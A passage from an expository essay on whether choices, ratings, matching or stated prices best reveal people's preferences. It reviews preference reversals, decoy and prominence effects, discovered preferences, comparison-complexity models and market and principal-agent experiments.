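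The model has one ratio for choice and another for matching, but none that belongs to the person apart from any task, so it can't be used to decide which weight is hers. Someone who thinks $200,000 is a shockingly low value for a life will suspect the matching answers, while someone who wonders what else the ministry could do with $43 million may suspect that the choosers avoided the trade-off. Both could be right, but neither could show it from the choices and matches alone.

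There are reasons to suspect choices in particular. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic thought that people who choose often take a shortcut by picking the option that is better on the most important attribute. This is easier than deciding how many dollars a life is worth, and it is easier to defend, since "it saves more lives" needs less explaining than "it saves fewer lives but at an attractive unit cost". Slovic gives a similar account of the people who chose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher money value on the computer. He suggests that people look for reasons when they choose, and that the reasons for wanting clean air are nobler.

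In *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* (1999), Fischer, Carmon and colleagues traced the effect to the goal of the task. People choosing between two options are trying to tell them apart, and the most important attribute is an obvious way to do it, whereas people matching two options are trying to make them equal and so have to balance one attribute against the other. Fischer and colleagues argue that the most important attribute gets more weight whenever the goal is to differentiate. If so, the extra weight comes from the goal of choosing, and paying people to concentrate harder may not remove it. A rating task can share the bias if people use it to separate better options from worse ones.

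This is the evidence we needed in the example of the two clocks. A defender of choice can no longer say that only prices have a known bias. She can still say that the bias in choice is smaller, or that giving extra weight to the most important attribute isn't a bias, because an important attribute should count for a lot. But the attribute is just as important when people match as when they choose, so its importance doesn't explain why its weight changes.

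Some psychologists doubt that there is a single scale on which lives, dollars and minutes could have a correct exchange rate. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, propose that people can compare options only in terms of a particular "covering value", which depends on their goals, motives or current state. Someone might compare two flats as places to work on one day and as places to entertain friends on another. On this account, the weights in the formula change because the person is answering a different question. This claim goes further than the prominence effect requires, since a person could have one scale of value and still apply it badly.

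### Side by side or one at a time

Choices also differ from most ratings and prices in that a person choosing between two options sees both of them, which psychologists call joint evaluation. A person rating or pricing usually considers one option at a time, which is called separate evaluation. The psychologist Christopher Hsee showed in 1996 that this difference can reverse a preference even when the response mode stays the same.

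Hsee asked people what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and was like new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. On average, people who saw both offered $27 for the larger dictionary and $19 for the smaller. People who saw only one offered $20 for the larger and $24 for the smaller.

Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to judge in isolation. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. When the dictionaries are side by side, people can judge the number of entries by comparing them. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, add that a person who considers a single object still compares it with something the experimenter didn't supply, usually other objects of the same kind.

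All of Hsee's participants stated prices, so a difference between choosing and pricing could not have produced the reversal. When a study has people choose between two things and then rate each on its own, it changes both the response mode and the setting, and either could cause a gap between the answers. If people choosing between the dictionaries had also rated both on one page, their ratings might well have agreed with their choices.

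The classic reversal experiments have this problem too, because participants chose between the bets in pairs and usually priced them singly. But this difference doesn't seem to explain all of the disagreement between methods. *Easier comparison of bets in evaluation does not reduce classical preference reversals* found that reversals were no less common when people could compare the bets more easily while evaluating them. In the road problem, people who filled in the missing number saw both programs together, yet their answers still disagreed sharply with the choices.

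Joint evaluation gives people more information, which is a point in favour of choice and side-by-side ratings. It can also make a difference look more important than it is. A shopper comparing two televisions in a store may pay extra for a slightly sharper picture that she would never notice at home, with only one television.

### Do prices resist context better than choices?

*Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences Elicited with Choice* (Lee, Mazar and Morewedge, 2026) reports 22 studies in which irrelevant features of the situation usually affected choices more than they affected prices. One would expect the reverse if choice were the cleanest way of asking. Some participants chose between options, while others stated buying or selling prices. The researchers varied the timing of the options, whether people were gaining or giving something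 up, or whether a third option was present.

In one experiment, participants compared two apartments. Apartment A had 475 square feet and was a five-minute walk from work, and B had 650 square feet and was 15 minutes away. Some participants also saw a decoy, a third apartment with 700 square feet and a 35-minute walk. The decoy makes B look like a sensible compromise, though it changes nothing about A or B. Among participants who chose between A and B, 51% picked B without the decoy and 79% with it. Among those who stated the rent they would pay, 82% put B higher without the decoy and 80% with it. The table shows this result and three others from Lee and colleagues.

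| Options | What changed | Preferred by choice | Preferred by price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two macarons, or three a week later | delivery now, or in about a year | three macarons: 43%, then 88% | three macarons: 76%, then 88% |
| Two lotteries, real money | getting a ticket, or giving one up | better lottery: 93%, then 58% | better lottery: 93%, then 90% |
| Apartments differing in size and commute | decoy absent, then present | apartment B: 51%, then 79% | apartment B: 82%, then 80% |
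| Apartments differing in commute and distance to a supermarket | decoy absent, then present | apartment B: 48%, then 64% | apartment B: 47%, then 61% |

The lottery result is the most damaging to the case for choice. One ticket offered a 50% chance of 50 cents, worth 25 cents on average. The other offered an 80% chance of $1.50 and a 20% chance of losing 10 cents, worth $1.18 on average. When participants held both tickets and had to choose one to give up, 42% gave up the better one. Some of them may have misread the question and ticked the lottery they liked, but people who had to state selling prices for the same two tickets rarely asked less for the better one.

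The macarons are weaker evidence than the decoy. Someone who wants a snack today has a reason to take two now, but that reason does not apply to a delivery in a year's time, so her choices may change because her situation has changed. It is harder to find a good reason for the decoy to matter.

The difference also doesn't depend on whether people tick a box or write down a number. In another version of the lottery experiment, participants only had to say which ticket they would pay more for, or charge more for. They were picking one of two options, just as in a choice, but their answers were as steady as ordinary prices. In some of the other experiments, almost everyone already put a higher price on the same option, so prices had little room to change. Lee and colleagues address this with an apartment experiment in which the shares were closer to 50%. The decoy raised B's share of choices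 from 19% to 43%, while the share of people who put a higher price on B went from 44% to 39%, which was not a significant change.

Lee and colleagues think stated prices are steadier because a question about money makes people recall what similar things cost. Those market prices come from outside the experiment, so they weaken the effect of whatever the experimenter has done to the options. The last row of the table supports this. Few people know how the distance to a supermarket affects rents, and when people couldn't rely on market prices, the decoy shifted stated prices about as much as it shifted choices.

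A further experiment raises doubt about what the steady prices measure. Participants imagined moving to a city where apartments rent for either $1.50 or $3.00 per square foot. For the 475-square-foot apartment, the median rent they were willing to pay was $712.50 in the cheaper city and $1,425 in the more expensive one. These figures are exactly 475 multiplied by $1.50 and by $3.00, so at least some participants seem to have calculated the going rent and written it down. That may be sensible, because nobody should pay more for an apartment than an identical one costs next door, but such answers mostly reflect the market price and would be the same even if the participants disliked large rooms.

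So the 22 studies are good evidence that choice isn't a clean measure of preference, but much weaker evidence that price is one. They also concern only the order of people's prices. The amounts still depend on the question. For example, participants asked more to sell a lottery ticket than they would pay to buy one. In *All Roads Lead to Rome?*, Gao and Jung found in five studies with 2,941 people that theoretically equivalent ways of asking for a price gave different amounts. People stated lower values when they worked through a list of prices than when they could write down any number.

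### How much the answers agree

The way a question is asked affects people's answers but does not wholly determine them. In a study reported by Kahneman and colleagues, 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco museum judged some of 37 public problems, such as the threat of pollution to the peregrine falcon. Each visitor used one of four measures: willingness to pay for a remedy, political support for it, the satisfaction they expected from contributing, or the importance of the problem. The researchers then ranked the problems by the average answer on each measure. The correlations between these rankings ran from 0.76 to 0.87, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Each measure agreed with itself only slightly better, at 0.85 to 0.90.

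They found much the same when 899 adults eligible for jury service judged companies whose products had injured people. Rankings of the companies by outrage, by how severely they deserved punishment and by punitive damages in dollars correlated at 0.80 to 0.92. But when the researchers described a company as larger, people awarded more dollars without being more outraged.

Kahneman and colleagues write an answer as the sum of three parts:

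X = A + S + e

A is a feeling about the object that all the measures share, S is the part specific to the response mode, and e is error. In their data A accounts for much more of the variation than S. The equation implies that the response mode will rarely change the order of two options when one is far ahead on A, but that a modest difference in S can cause a reversal when they are nearly level on A. Lichtenstein and Slovic built their H and L bets to have nearly equal expected values, so they were testing pairs for which the response mode had the most influence.

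This limits the psychologists' conclusion without refuting it. Different ways of asking will probably give the same answer about whether the public cares more about clean water or parking, but they may not agree when two options are close. The averages also come from different groups of people, and Kahneman and colleagues warn that they don't necessarily describe individuals. In all the measures, people judged each case on its own and never chose directly between two. The correlations therefore show that several kinds of rating and price measure something in common, but leave open whether choices measure it too. Kahneman and colleagues say that separate attitudes to two objects need not predict which one a person will favour when she compares them.

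They also think that dollar answers are less precise than ratings and easier to bias. This is compatible with the finding that prices resist the influence of context, because the two results concern different goods. People can price an apartment by its going rate, but they have no market to consult when pricing the survival of a falcon.

### Discovered preferences

Charles Plott, one of the economists who had tried to make preference reversals disappear, gave the best-known reply to the idea of constructed preference. In 1996 he proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have coherent preferences but have to find out what they are through practice, feedback and reflection. In an unfamiliar task, he argued, people's answers are impulsive and partly random. With experience and real incentives, their answers become more systematic and start to reflect what they want.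 Eventually they also learn to take account of how rational others are. On this view, experiments in which students price gambles for the first time are a poor way to measure their preferences.

The hypothesis fits some of the evidence, since reversals did eventually disappear in markets with repetition, feedback and penalties for inconsistency. But consistency alone can't establish it, because people who lose money each time they contradict themselves will learn to stop, whether or not they have discovered anything about their tastes. They could change their prices to match their choices, their choices to match their prices, or both to match what other traders are doing.

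To support discovery, an experiment would have to show that practice leads people to the same ranking wherever they start. Suppose one group practises by choosing between H and L and another by pricing them. If people already have a preference, the two groups should end up with similar rankings, apart from chance differences. If the first group settles on H and the second on L, the training has shaped the preference. The ranking should also hold when people face similar bets outside the market, without the penalties.

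Some evidence on starting points goes against Plott. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked people to consider an arbitrary number, such as one taken from their social security number, before valuing ordinary products or mildly unpleasant experiences. The number influenced their first valuations. Their later valuations were consistent with the first, and they asked for more money to hear a longer unpleasant noise than a shorter one, so each person seemed to have stable preferences. Experience didn't reduce the number's influence, and market forces didn't necessarily reduce it either. These experiments are more about how much people value things than about which of two things they prefer, but they show that people's answers can become consistent without converging on the same value.

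Even if Plott is right, his hypothesis does not give choice priority. Once people have fully discovered their preferences, their choices, ratings and stated prices should all reflect them, and until then all three are unreliable. Choice would have an advantage only if people's first choices predicted their eventual preferences better than their first stated prices did.

Psychologists who believe that people construct their preferences also favour helping them to think before they answer. In *Valuing Environmental Resources*, Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic criticised surveys that just ask people what they would pay to protect, say, a wetland. They wanted survey designers to work as architects who help to build a defensible value, rather than as archaeologists who uncover one. Their method takes people through the separate things they care about and then combines these into an overall judgement.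 On Plott's view, a good procedure of this kind should lead a person to what she wanted all along, but on the psychologists' view, two equally good procedures might lead her to different answers.

The difference matters most where people get no practice. The philosopher Douglas MacLean, whose work on informed consent Slovic discusses, argued that a doctor who explains the options and asks for a decision is helping to construct the patient's preference, and should do so knowingly and without dominating her. A patient usually decides about surgery only once, while a regular trader may have hundreds of rounds to discover what she wants. The patient's doctor can't use Plott's hypothesis to determine which of her unpractised answers to act on.

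## When choices and prices disagree, which of them is in error?

When someone chooses H but asks a higher price for L, the conflict doesn't show which answer is wrong. In 1990 Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman tried to find out by adding a third option, a sure sum of money.

### Adding a sure sum

The woman chooses H over L but asks $7 for H and $12 for L. A sure $9 lies between her two prices, so they imply that she prefers L to $9 and $9 to H. An experimenter can check this by asking her to choose between $9 and each bet, which gives four possible results. The last column shows how often each one occurred in a second study, which used delayed payments instead of bets.

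| Her choices when offered $9 | Diagnosis | Cases with delayed payments |
|---|---|---|
| L over $9, and $9 over H | her choices are intransitive | 16 |
| $9 over L, and $9 over H | she overpriced L | 57 |
| L over $9, and H over $9 | she underpriced H | 12 |
| $9 over L, and H over $9 | she overpriced L and underpriced H | 19 |

In the first row, her choices agree with both of her prices. But she has also chosen H over L, so her choices are circular, and no pair of prices could agree with all of them. In the second row, she takes $9 rather than a bet she wouldn't sell for less than $12. In the third, she passes up $9 to take a bet she had offered to sell for $7.

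With bets, about 10% of the cases were intransitive and the other 90% were failures of procedure invariance. Overpricing of L alone accounted for nearly two-thirds of all cases, and most of the rest involved a low price for H.

The second study gave similar results. Participants considered imaginary payments ranging from $1,525 in six months to $3,550 in ten years. A smaller, sooner payment served as H and a larger, later one as L. Participants stated the least immediate cash they would take for each payment, and also chose between the payments and fixed sums of cash. Of the 104 reversals that Tversky and colleagues classified, 15% were intransitive and 55% came from overpricing the later payment alone. *Revisiting the diagnosis of intertemporal preference reversals* (Li and Loomes, 2022) reprints the counts.

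### What "overpriced" is measured against

L is overpriced only by the standard of people's choices. Someone who trusted prices could just as well say that people undervalue L when they choose, so these results don't show that the prices are wrong. Tversky and colleagues recognised this, and said that their labels don't mean that the bias lies in the price.

The woman's choices can agree with one another and still undervalue L. In the most common case, she takes $9 over H, H over L and $9 over L. These choices are consistent with one another and with her $7 price for H, so a defender of choice might argue that her $12 price for L is the error. However, all three choices come from the same method. If choosing leads her to give too much weight to the chance of winning, she will pass over L for both H and the $9 for the same reason.

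In *Preference Reversals*, Alós–Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2015) found that people took significantly longer to make choices that conflicted with their prices than choices that didn't. They argue that reversals occur because people evaluate bets imprecisely, and that most go the same way because people overprice L. If they are right, some of the choices in reversals are mistakes too, and in those cases the price may be the better guide to preference.

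### A model that blames the price

The strongest current argument that prices are at fault comes from two economists, Shubatt and Yang, who first posted *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* in 2024 and revised it in October 2026. They argue that people find options hard to compare when one is better in some ways and worse in others, and that L is harder to compare with money than H is. In their model, how easily someone can compare options x and y rises with this ratio:

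|v(x) − v(y)| / d(x, y)

The ratio divides the difference in value between the options by their dissimilarity, which is the sum of their differences on every feature, whichever option each difference favours.

Three phone plans from the paper show how the ratio works. Plan A costs $11 a month and $3.45 per gigabyte of data, and Plan B costs $10.95 a month and $4.45 per gigabyte. For a customer who uses 10 gigabytes, A costs 5 cents more in fees and $10 less in data. A is $9.95 cheaper overall and the differences add up to $10.05, so the ratio is 0.99. Plan C costs $32 a month but $1.60 per gigabyte. Compared with B, it costs $21.05 more in fees and $28.50 less in data. C is $7.45 cheaper overall, but the differences add up to $49.55, so the ratio is only 0.15. The ratio reaches its maximum of 1 when one option is at least as good as the other in every respect.

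If a person cares only about average winnings, the dissimilarity between a bet and a sure sum is the average gap between that sum and what the bet pays. When she compares each bet with a sum $1 below its expected value, the ratio is about 0.25 for H but only 0.07 for L, because L almost always pays nothing and occasionally pays $100, and both outcomes are far from any reasonable price.

In the model, a person choosing between two options receives a noisy signal of which one is better. The signal is right more often than not, and she has no other reason to favour either option, so she picks the better one more than half the time. As the comparison gets harder, her choices become more random, but she never picks the worse option more often than the better one. Shubatt and Yang describe choices between two options as noisy but unbiased in this sense.

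Shubatt and Yang model pricing differently, as a list of sure sums running from nothing up to the bet's prize. On each row, the person chooses between the bet and the sum. She knows how the sums rank but is unsure where the bet belongs among them. If she had no idea, every position would seem equally likely, and on average she would put the bet in the middle. The harder the comparison, the more her answer moves towards the middle.

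For L, the middle of the list is $50, far above the bet's expected value of $8.33. For H, the middle is $5, somewhat below the expected value of $7.78. The pull towards the middle therefore raises the price of L a lot and lowers the price of H a little. A person who prefers H and usually chooses it can still put a higher price on L.

### Answering in probabilities and dates

The model also predicts when reversals should disappear. Suppose people match each bet to an equally good chance of winning $24, instead of to a sum of money. A 19% chance of $23.50 is now easy to match, since it is almost the same as a 19% chance of $24. A 94% chance of $4.75 is now the hard one to match, and the pull towards the middle should raise its value.

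Shubatt and Yang tested this with 151 people, who chose between safer and riskier bets and also valued each bet, some using a list of sure sums and others a list of probabilities. When people valued the bets in money, the usual reversal appeared, and the median values favoured the riskier bet in all nine pairings, although the difference was statistically significant in only six. When people valued them in probabilities, the medians favoured the safer bet in all nine, as the choices did.

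A second experiment, with 152 people, replaced the bets with delayed payments, such as $8.25 in 30 days and $27 in 750 days. Reversals appeared again when people valued the payments in immediate cash. When they instead stated what delay would make $27.50 as attractive as each payment, they valued the sooner payments more highly, in line with their choices. No one seems to have tested this before, so the result is better evidence for the model than another success with bets would be.

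The participants also reported how unsure they were of their valuations. Those who answered in money were 56% more uncertain about the riskier bets than about the safer ones, while those who answered in probabilities were 16% less uncertain about the riskier bets. This pattern is consistent with the difficulty coming from comparing a bet with a particular unit rather than from the bet itself.

Collins and James (2015), in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, also found fewer reversals when people answered in probabilities, and concluded that random choice could account for those that remained. But the random-choice model they used can't explain a reversal in median prices like the one Shubatt and Yang found. The results also count against regret theory, in which people choose partly to avoid wishing they had picked the other option. It attributes reversals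 to intransitive choices and predicts that the reversals will persist when people answer in probabilities.

### What the model takes for granted

These experiments are good evidence that the unit in which people answer distorts their valuations. They are much weaker evidence that choices are undistorted, because Shubatt and Yang assume this in their model. They assume that the signal favours the better option and that its noise favours neither. They also assume a form of transitivity. If someone picks x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, she must pick x over z at least half the time. The model therefore excludes the prominence effect, in which the act of choosing leads people to give extra weight to the most important attribute.

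The data can't fully make up for this. Shubatt and Yang found that people contradicted themselves more often when the ratio was low. With phone plans, people changed their answer to a repeated question about 5% of the time when one plan was nearly as good or better in every respect, and more than four times as often when the trade-offs were hardest. But these reversals measure noise. To count errors in choices between bets or delayed payments, Shubatt and Yang compared them with preferences they had estimated from choices, so a bias that affected all of the choices would have become part of the standard.

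The agreement between choices and valuations stated as probabilities also does not show that either is accurate. According to the model, the list of probabilities also distorts valuations, but in favour of the safer bet. The reversal disappears because this distortion favours the same bet as the choices do. If choices also favoured the safer bet too strongly, the two methods would still agree.

The model's defence of choice also applies only when a person chooses between two options with no others in view. Shubatt and Yang prove that a third option can make people more likely to pick the worse of the other two. Suppose x is slightly better than y but the two are very hard to compare, and a third option, z, is worse than both and easier to compare with y than with x. A person can see that y beats z, which counts in y's favour, but she learns less about x. She will then pick y over x more than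 half the time. The decoy apartment that shifted people's choices but hardly moved their prices may have worked this way.

The price list has the same problem, since every row is a choice between a bet and a sum of money. The presence of the other sums distorts the person's answers, not the fact that she is pricing instead of choosing. The model therefore supports choices made in isolation over choices presented alongside others, which is a narrower claim than that choice is better than pricing. It also applies less directly to the early experiments, in which people named their prices without seeing a list. Shubatt and Yang don't favour any method in advance, as they think the right one depends on what a researcher wants to learn.

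### Choices that contradict one another

If choices between two options were merely noisy, a person who repeated the same choices several times should show a consistent ranking, apart from chance. Li and Loomes tested this with delayed payments and found many people who appeared to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

One criticism of the 1990 diagnosis is that Tversky and colleagues classified a reversal only if their sure sum fell between the person's two prices. This left out 192 of the 296 reversals in the study of delayed payments, and it meant that the method could never show that someone had overpriced H.

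Suppose the woman's choices between bets and cash show that she values L at about $6.50 and H at about $5.50, although she asks $12 and $7. Offered $9, she takes it over either bet, and the 1990 method classifies her as having overpriced L alone. But if the experimenter had offered $6, she would have chosen L over $6 and $6 over H, while still choosing H over L. The method doesn't detect this intransitivity because $6 is below both of her prices. It also doesn't detect that she overprices H, asking $7 for a bet she would give up for $6.

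Li and Loomes therefore asked people to choose between each payment and each of eleven sums of cash, from £400 to £1,400. They used only one pair of imaginary payments, £1,600 in 18 months and £2,500 in five years, but asked each person every question four times, with other tasks in between. People also used a slider to state directly how much cash today would be as good as each payment. The table shows average values for the 102 people in the main analysis, and the yearly return that each value implies.

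| | £1,600 in 18 months | £2,500 in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Value implied by choices against cash | £879 | £892 |
| Value stated directly | £1,245 | £1,500 |
| Yearly return implied by choices | 49% | 23% |
| Yearly return implied by stated values | 18% | 11% |

When people chose directly between the two payments, 70 of the 102 took the sooner one at least three times out of four. Yet their choices against cash implied almost the same average value for both. Thirty-eight people usually chose the sooner payment over the later one, even though their choices against cash implied that the later one was worth more. Only two people showed the opposite conflict. When Li and Loomes treated differences of £25 or less as ties, the counts fell to 29 and one. These figures don't use stated prices, so overpricing can't explain them.

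A defender of choice can reply that inconsistent answers could explain some of these cases. Li and Loomes inferred the value of each payment from how often a person took the cash. Random answers would give a value of £900, the middle of the range, so inconsistency pulls the inferred value towards £900. People were less consistent about the later payment, which for some of them could have raised its inferred value above that of the sooner one even if their preferences were not circular. It is hard to say how many of the 38 cases arose this way, but the experiment still makes it difficult to accept that intransitive choices cause only a small share of these reversals.

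Most people also stated a higher value for each payment than their choices implied, 84 of the 102 for the sooner payment and 94 for the later one. Part of the gap in the averages may arise because the method capped the value that choices could imply at about £1,450, while the slider had no such cap. But the medians differed in the same direction. For the sooner payment, the median was £900 from choices and £1,050 as stated, and for the later one it was £875 from choices and £1,425 as stated.

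Li and Loomes suggest that the values implied by choices may be too low, rather than the stated values too high. Someone who treats £879 today as equal to £1,600 in 18 months is asking for a return of 49% a year. The rates implied by stated values are closer to those found in much of economic life. This comparison is useful because it checks both methods against evidence from outside them. It doesn't prove that the choices are mistaken, since some people may be that impatient. But a government that took its discount rate from such choices would give very little weight to benefits a decade away.

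### Do markets show that choice was right?

Another way to settle the dispute is to let people practise and see which answer they give up. In *The preference reversal phenomenon*, Grether and Cox (1996) had people value bets in repeated auctions. The person who asked the lowest price sold her bet and received the second-lowest price, so she had no reason to misstate what the bet was worth to her. In the first round the usual reversals appeared, whether or not people played for money. After five rounds people's prices generally agreed with their choices, and the usual reversal was no more common than its opposite.

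Repetition alone didn't have this effect. When people priced bets individually under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak scheme, their answers at first resembled those in the auction, but the results differed by the fifth repetition. Something about the auction seems to have made prices agree with choices.

According to Plott's discovered preference hypothesis, the auction taught people what they wanted, and their choices had been right from the start. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) offers a different explanation, noting that the prices people asked in this experiment tended to follow earlier market prices. When the second-lowest price becomes the market price, it is below what most people ask, so most people who copy it will ask less next time. The effect should be greatest for L, because its large prize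 leaves people less sure what price is sensible. The price of L would then fall, and reversals would become rarer, even if nobody had learned anything about their own tastes.

To remove this bias, Loomes and colleagues used the median price as the market price. They put 175 students through six rounds of each auction and then had them choose once between an 81% chance of £4 and a 19% chance of £18. In the first round of selling, 49 students made the usual reversal and 10 made the opposite one. In the sixth round the figures were 42 and 19, a slightly higher total. When the students bid to buy the bets, the figures barely changed, from 39 and 10 to 41 and 12. But the gap between buying and selling prices did shrink, so the auctions were long enough to change people's behaviour.

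People give up their reversals when inconsistency directly costs them money. Loomes and colleagues describe experiments by Chu and Chu in which anyone whose prices conflicted with her choices had to make a circle of trades that left her poorer. People soon became consistent, and they stayed consistent with new pairs of bets. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren later found that this consistency carried over to imaginary lotteries with prizes such as seeing a grizzly bear, and that people achieved it mainly by lowering their prices for L. This is some evidence for choice, because they could instead have become consistent by choosing L. However, prices may be easier to change than choices, or the losses may make people wary of long shots in general. Cherry and Shogren later found that the same training tended to lower people's valuations of unlikely prizes even where no reversal was possible.

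Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009), in *Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones*, tested two explanations of what happens in repeated auctions. They found little support for the idea that people follow earlier prices, which counts against the explanation Loomes and colleagues proposed. They found strong support for the idea that people lower their bids after a bad result. If a losing bet counts as a bad result, L will produce far more bad results than H, although people could already expect this from the printed odds.

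Braga and colleagues also kept the auctions going after the usual reversals had disappeared, and the opposite reversal emerged. If choices had revealed the true ranking all along, and people had been learning from the market to price accordingly, prices should have stayed in line with choices once the two agreed.

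## Which kind of answer is more accurate when it can be checked?

In the experiments with sure sums, price lists and auctions, nobody knew what the bets were really worth to the participants or could be certain which answer was wrong. To get around this, researchers can tell people what to value and see which kind of answer reflects those values most accurately. They can also collect ratings and prices first and see which better predicts what the same people later choose.

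### Acting on someone else's values

Huber, Ariely and Fischer (2002), in *Expressing Preferences in a Principal-Agent Task*, asked 80 MBA students to imagine working for a company that sold ski trips. Each trip had five features with three levels each, such as a cost of $900, $600 or $300. Bars on the screen showed how much the company valued each improvement. In one version, cost carried 36% of the total weight, slope quality 28%, the chance of excellent snow 16%, travel time 11% and night life 9%. The students earned $10, plus about $5 that depended on how closely their answers followed the bars, so they had a reason to express the company's values instead of their own.

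The students first did practice exercises. In one, they had to find the price that would make a trip with a 90% chance of excellent snow exactly as good as a $300 trip with a 50% chance. The better snow is worth 16 points to the company and a saving of $600 is worth 36, so the snow is worth 16/36 of $600, or about $267. Adding that to $300 gives the right answer, about $570. The students weren't given the numbers or a ruler, so they had to judge the bars by eye.

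Each student then chose the best of three trips 18 times, rated 18 single trips from 1 to 9, and matched 18 pairs by filling in a missing value, such as the cost. Huber and colleagues pooled the answers, estimated the weights that best explained them, and compared those weights with the bars.

The researchers checked whether students gave the most important feature too much or too little weight, and whether students overvalued the step from a feature's worst level to its middle one. In the first study, that step was worth as much to the company as the step from middle to best, so it should have made up half the value of each feature's range. A second study, with 60 students, used steps of unequal value.

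| | Choice | Rating | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study: error in weight on the top feature | −7% | −9% | +46% |
| First study: error in weight on the low end | +39% | +18% | +6% |
| First study: seconds per answer | 19 | 11 | 26 |
| First study: confidence, out of 100 | 63 | 57 | 43 |
| Second study: error in weight on the top feature | −9% | −21% | +23% |
| Second study: error in weight on the low end | +30% | +21% | −5% |
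| Second study: seconds per answer | 48 | 20 | 53 |
| Second study: confidence, out of 100 | 59 | 51 | 51 |

In the first study, matching raised the weight of the top feature from 36% to about 53%. When that feature was cost, the better snow would be worth only about $135 at these weights, although it was worth $267 to the company. Scale compatibility raises the price of L because the dollars there are a prize. With ski trips the dollars are a cost, so the same effect leads people to put too low a price on everything else. Huber and colleagues warn that an employer who asks staff to put a dollar value on a new health benefit will probably get too low a figure for the same reason.

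The bias doesn't seem specific to money. For three of the four groups in the first study, the most important feature was slope quality or the wait for the lift, and they gave their matching answers in those units, with much the same results. However, students always answered in units of the most important feature, so matching alone can't show whether they overweighted it because they were answering in its units or because it was important. Huber and colleagues attribute the overweighting to the units because the same feature got no extra weight in choice.

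Choices erred differently, by giving too much weight to the step from worst to middle. That step should have made up 50% of a feature's range, but it made up about 70%, an increase of 39%. The students treated the difference between poor and fair night life as more than twice as important as the difference between fair and good, although the two sections of the bar were the same length. Ratings had a milder version of this error, with the step making up about 59% of the range.

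When people choose for themselves, nobody can say whether such caution is a mistake. A skier may really hate a dull evening more than she enjoys a lively one. The company had no such feelings, so the extra weight on bad features was an error. This error almost vanished when the same students did the matching task, so they hadn't simply misread the bars.

### Why each method fails in its own way

A student choosing between three trips has fifteen pieces of information to consider. She can simplify the choice by rejecting any trip with a very bad feature and comparing the rest, but then a rejected trip's good features can't make up for the bad one. Loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain, may give bad features even more weight if students treat the middle level of a feature as normal and anything below it as a loss.

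A student rating one trip has less to read, but with no other trip on the screen, she has to judge it against the trips she remembers, which again encourages her to treat the middle level as normal. She must also decide what a rating of 6 means. Matching avoids both problems by making her look at the differences between two trips, and a difference of two hours is the same wherever it falls on the scale. But she probably starts from the cost of the trip already priced and adjusts too little, as people do when pricing bets.

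Students felt most confident about their choices, even though choice showed the worst bias against bad features. This may be partly because rejecting options leaves less to think about, and students also rated choice the easiest task. Someone who has rejected a trip for its night life has no reason to notice that she never considered its snow. The students' confidence may also have been partly justified, because a student can get the weights wrong and still pick the right trip if it is clearly better than the others. Huber and colleagues measured errors in weights, which is a stricter test than counting how often students chose correctly.

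Matching may have had an unfair advantage in the first study, because people who simply treat every step as equal will look accurate whenever the steps really are equal. The second study therefore gave some features 72% of their value in the lower step and others only 29%. Matching followed both patterns well. Ratings hardly distinguished between them, so they were little help in identifying which improvements the company cared about most. Choices were still biased against bad features, mainly where the company put most of the value in the upper step.

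Students in the second study spent 29 seconds longer on each choice than students in the first, but only 9 seconds longer on each rating. Huber and colleagues suggest that extra thought helps less with rating because the hard part is turning a value into a number on an arbitrary scale. Ratings were also at a disadvantage because the students practised choosing and matching with feedback, but for rating they only saw which trips counted as a 1 and a 9.

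The prominence effect didn't appear in the students' choices. If anything, students weighted the top three or four features too equally. This is some evidence against the theory that the goal of telling options apart causes the effect, since the students had that goal too. But most studies of prominence used two features, and these trips had five. The bars also kept every feature's weight in view. People who choose for themselves have no bars, and may rely on the most important feature because they haven't worked out how much the others matter.

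The main limit of the method is that it tests only the last of the three steps into which Huber and colleagues divide a judgement: understanding the options, deciding on the trade-offs and expressing them. The results therefore set something like an upper limit on how well people can do. A patient comparing surgery with physiotherapy has no bars to show her what she values, and the question that best helps her work that out may not be the one that best expresses values she already has. Matching might make her think about how much pain a quicker recovery is worth, or it might just produce a guess.

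### Lotteries with a best answer

Another approach lets people judge for themselves, but among options that everyone should rank the same way. In *Optimizing Choice Architectures*, Schneider, Deck and colleagues (2018) offered 120 students sixteen lotteries, each paying either $20 or nothing. A table showed which of twelve types of card won in each lottery, and how many of each type were in a deck of 100. The best lottery won on 80 cards and the worst on 35. Because the prize was always the same, the lottery with the most winning cards was best for every player, however cautious.

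Each student responded to the problem in six ways, with the cards rearranged each time. Ratings used a seven-step scale from a neutral face to a happy one, and prices ranged from $0 to $20. Students did not pay these prices. Each played the lottery she had rated or priced highest, with ties broken at random, so all six methods had the same consequences.

| Method | Found the best lottery | Average rank of lottery obtained | Median time in seconds |
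|---|---|---|---|
| One choice from all 16 | 74.2% | 2.2 | 79 |
| Choices from groups of four, then a final | 75.8% | 2.1 | 172 |
| Ratings, all 16 in view | 71.8% | 2.5 | 150 |
| Prices, all 16 in view | 67.7% | 3.1 | 180 |
| Ratings, one lottery at a time | 58.5% | 3.2 | 135 |
| Prices, one lottery at a time | 52.3% | 3.8 | 161 |

Choice did best, then ratings, then prices, and a single choice was also the quickest method. The order was the same when 60 new students considered the lotteries four at a time, with 58% finding the best lottery by choice, 52% by rating and 40% by pricing. But most of these differences were small. Schneider and colleagues found that when students could see all the lotteries, the methods did not differ significantly in how often students found the best one. The average rank of the lottery obtained was significantly better with choice than with pricing, but not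 significantly better than with rating.

Seeing the options together made a bigger difference. It raised success by 13 percentage points for ratings and 15 for prices, and both increases were significant. Success was 22 points higher with one choice from the full set than with prices stated one at a time. About two-thirds of that gap comes from having all the lotteries in view, so someone who compared only these two methods might credit too much of it to choice.

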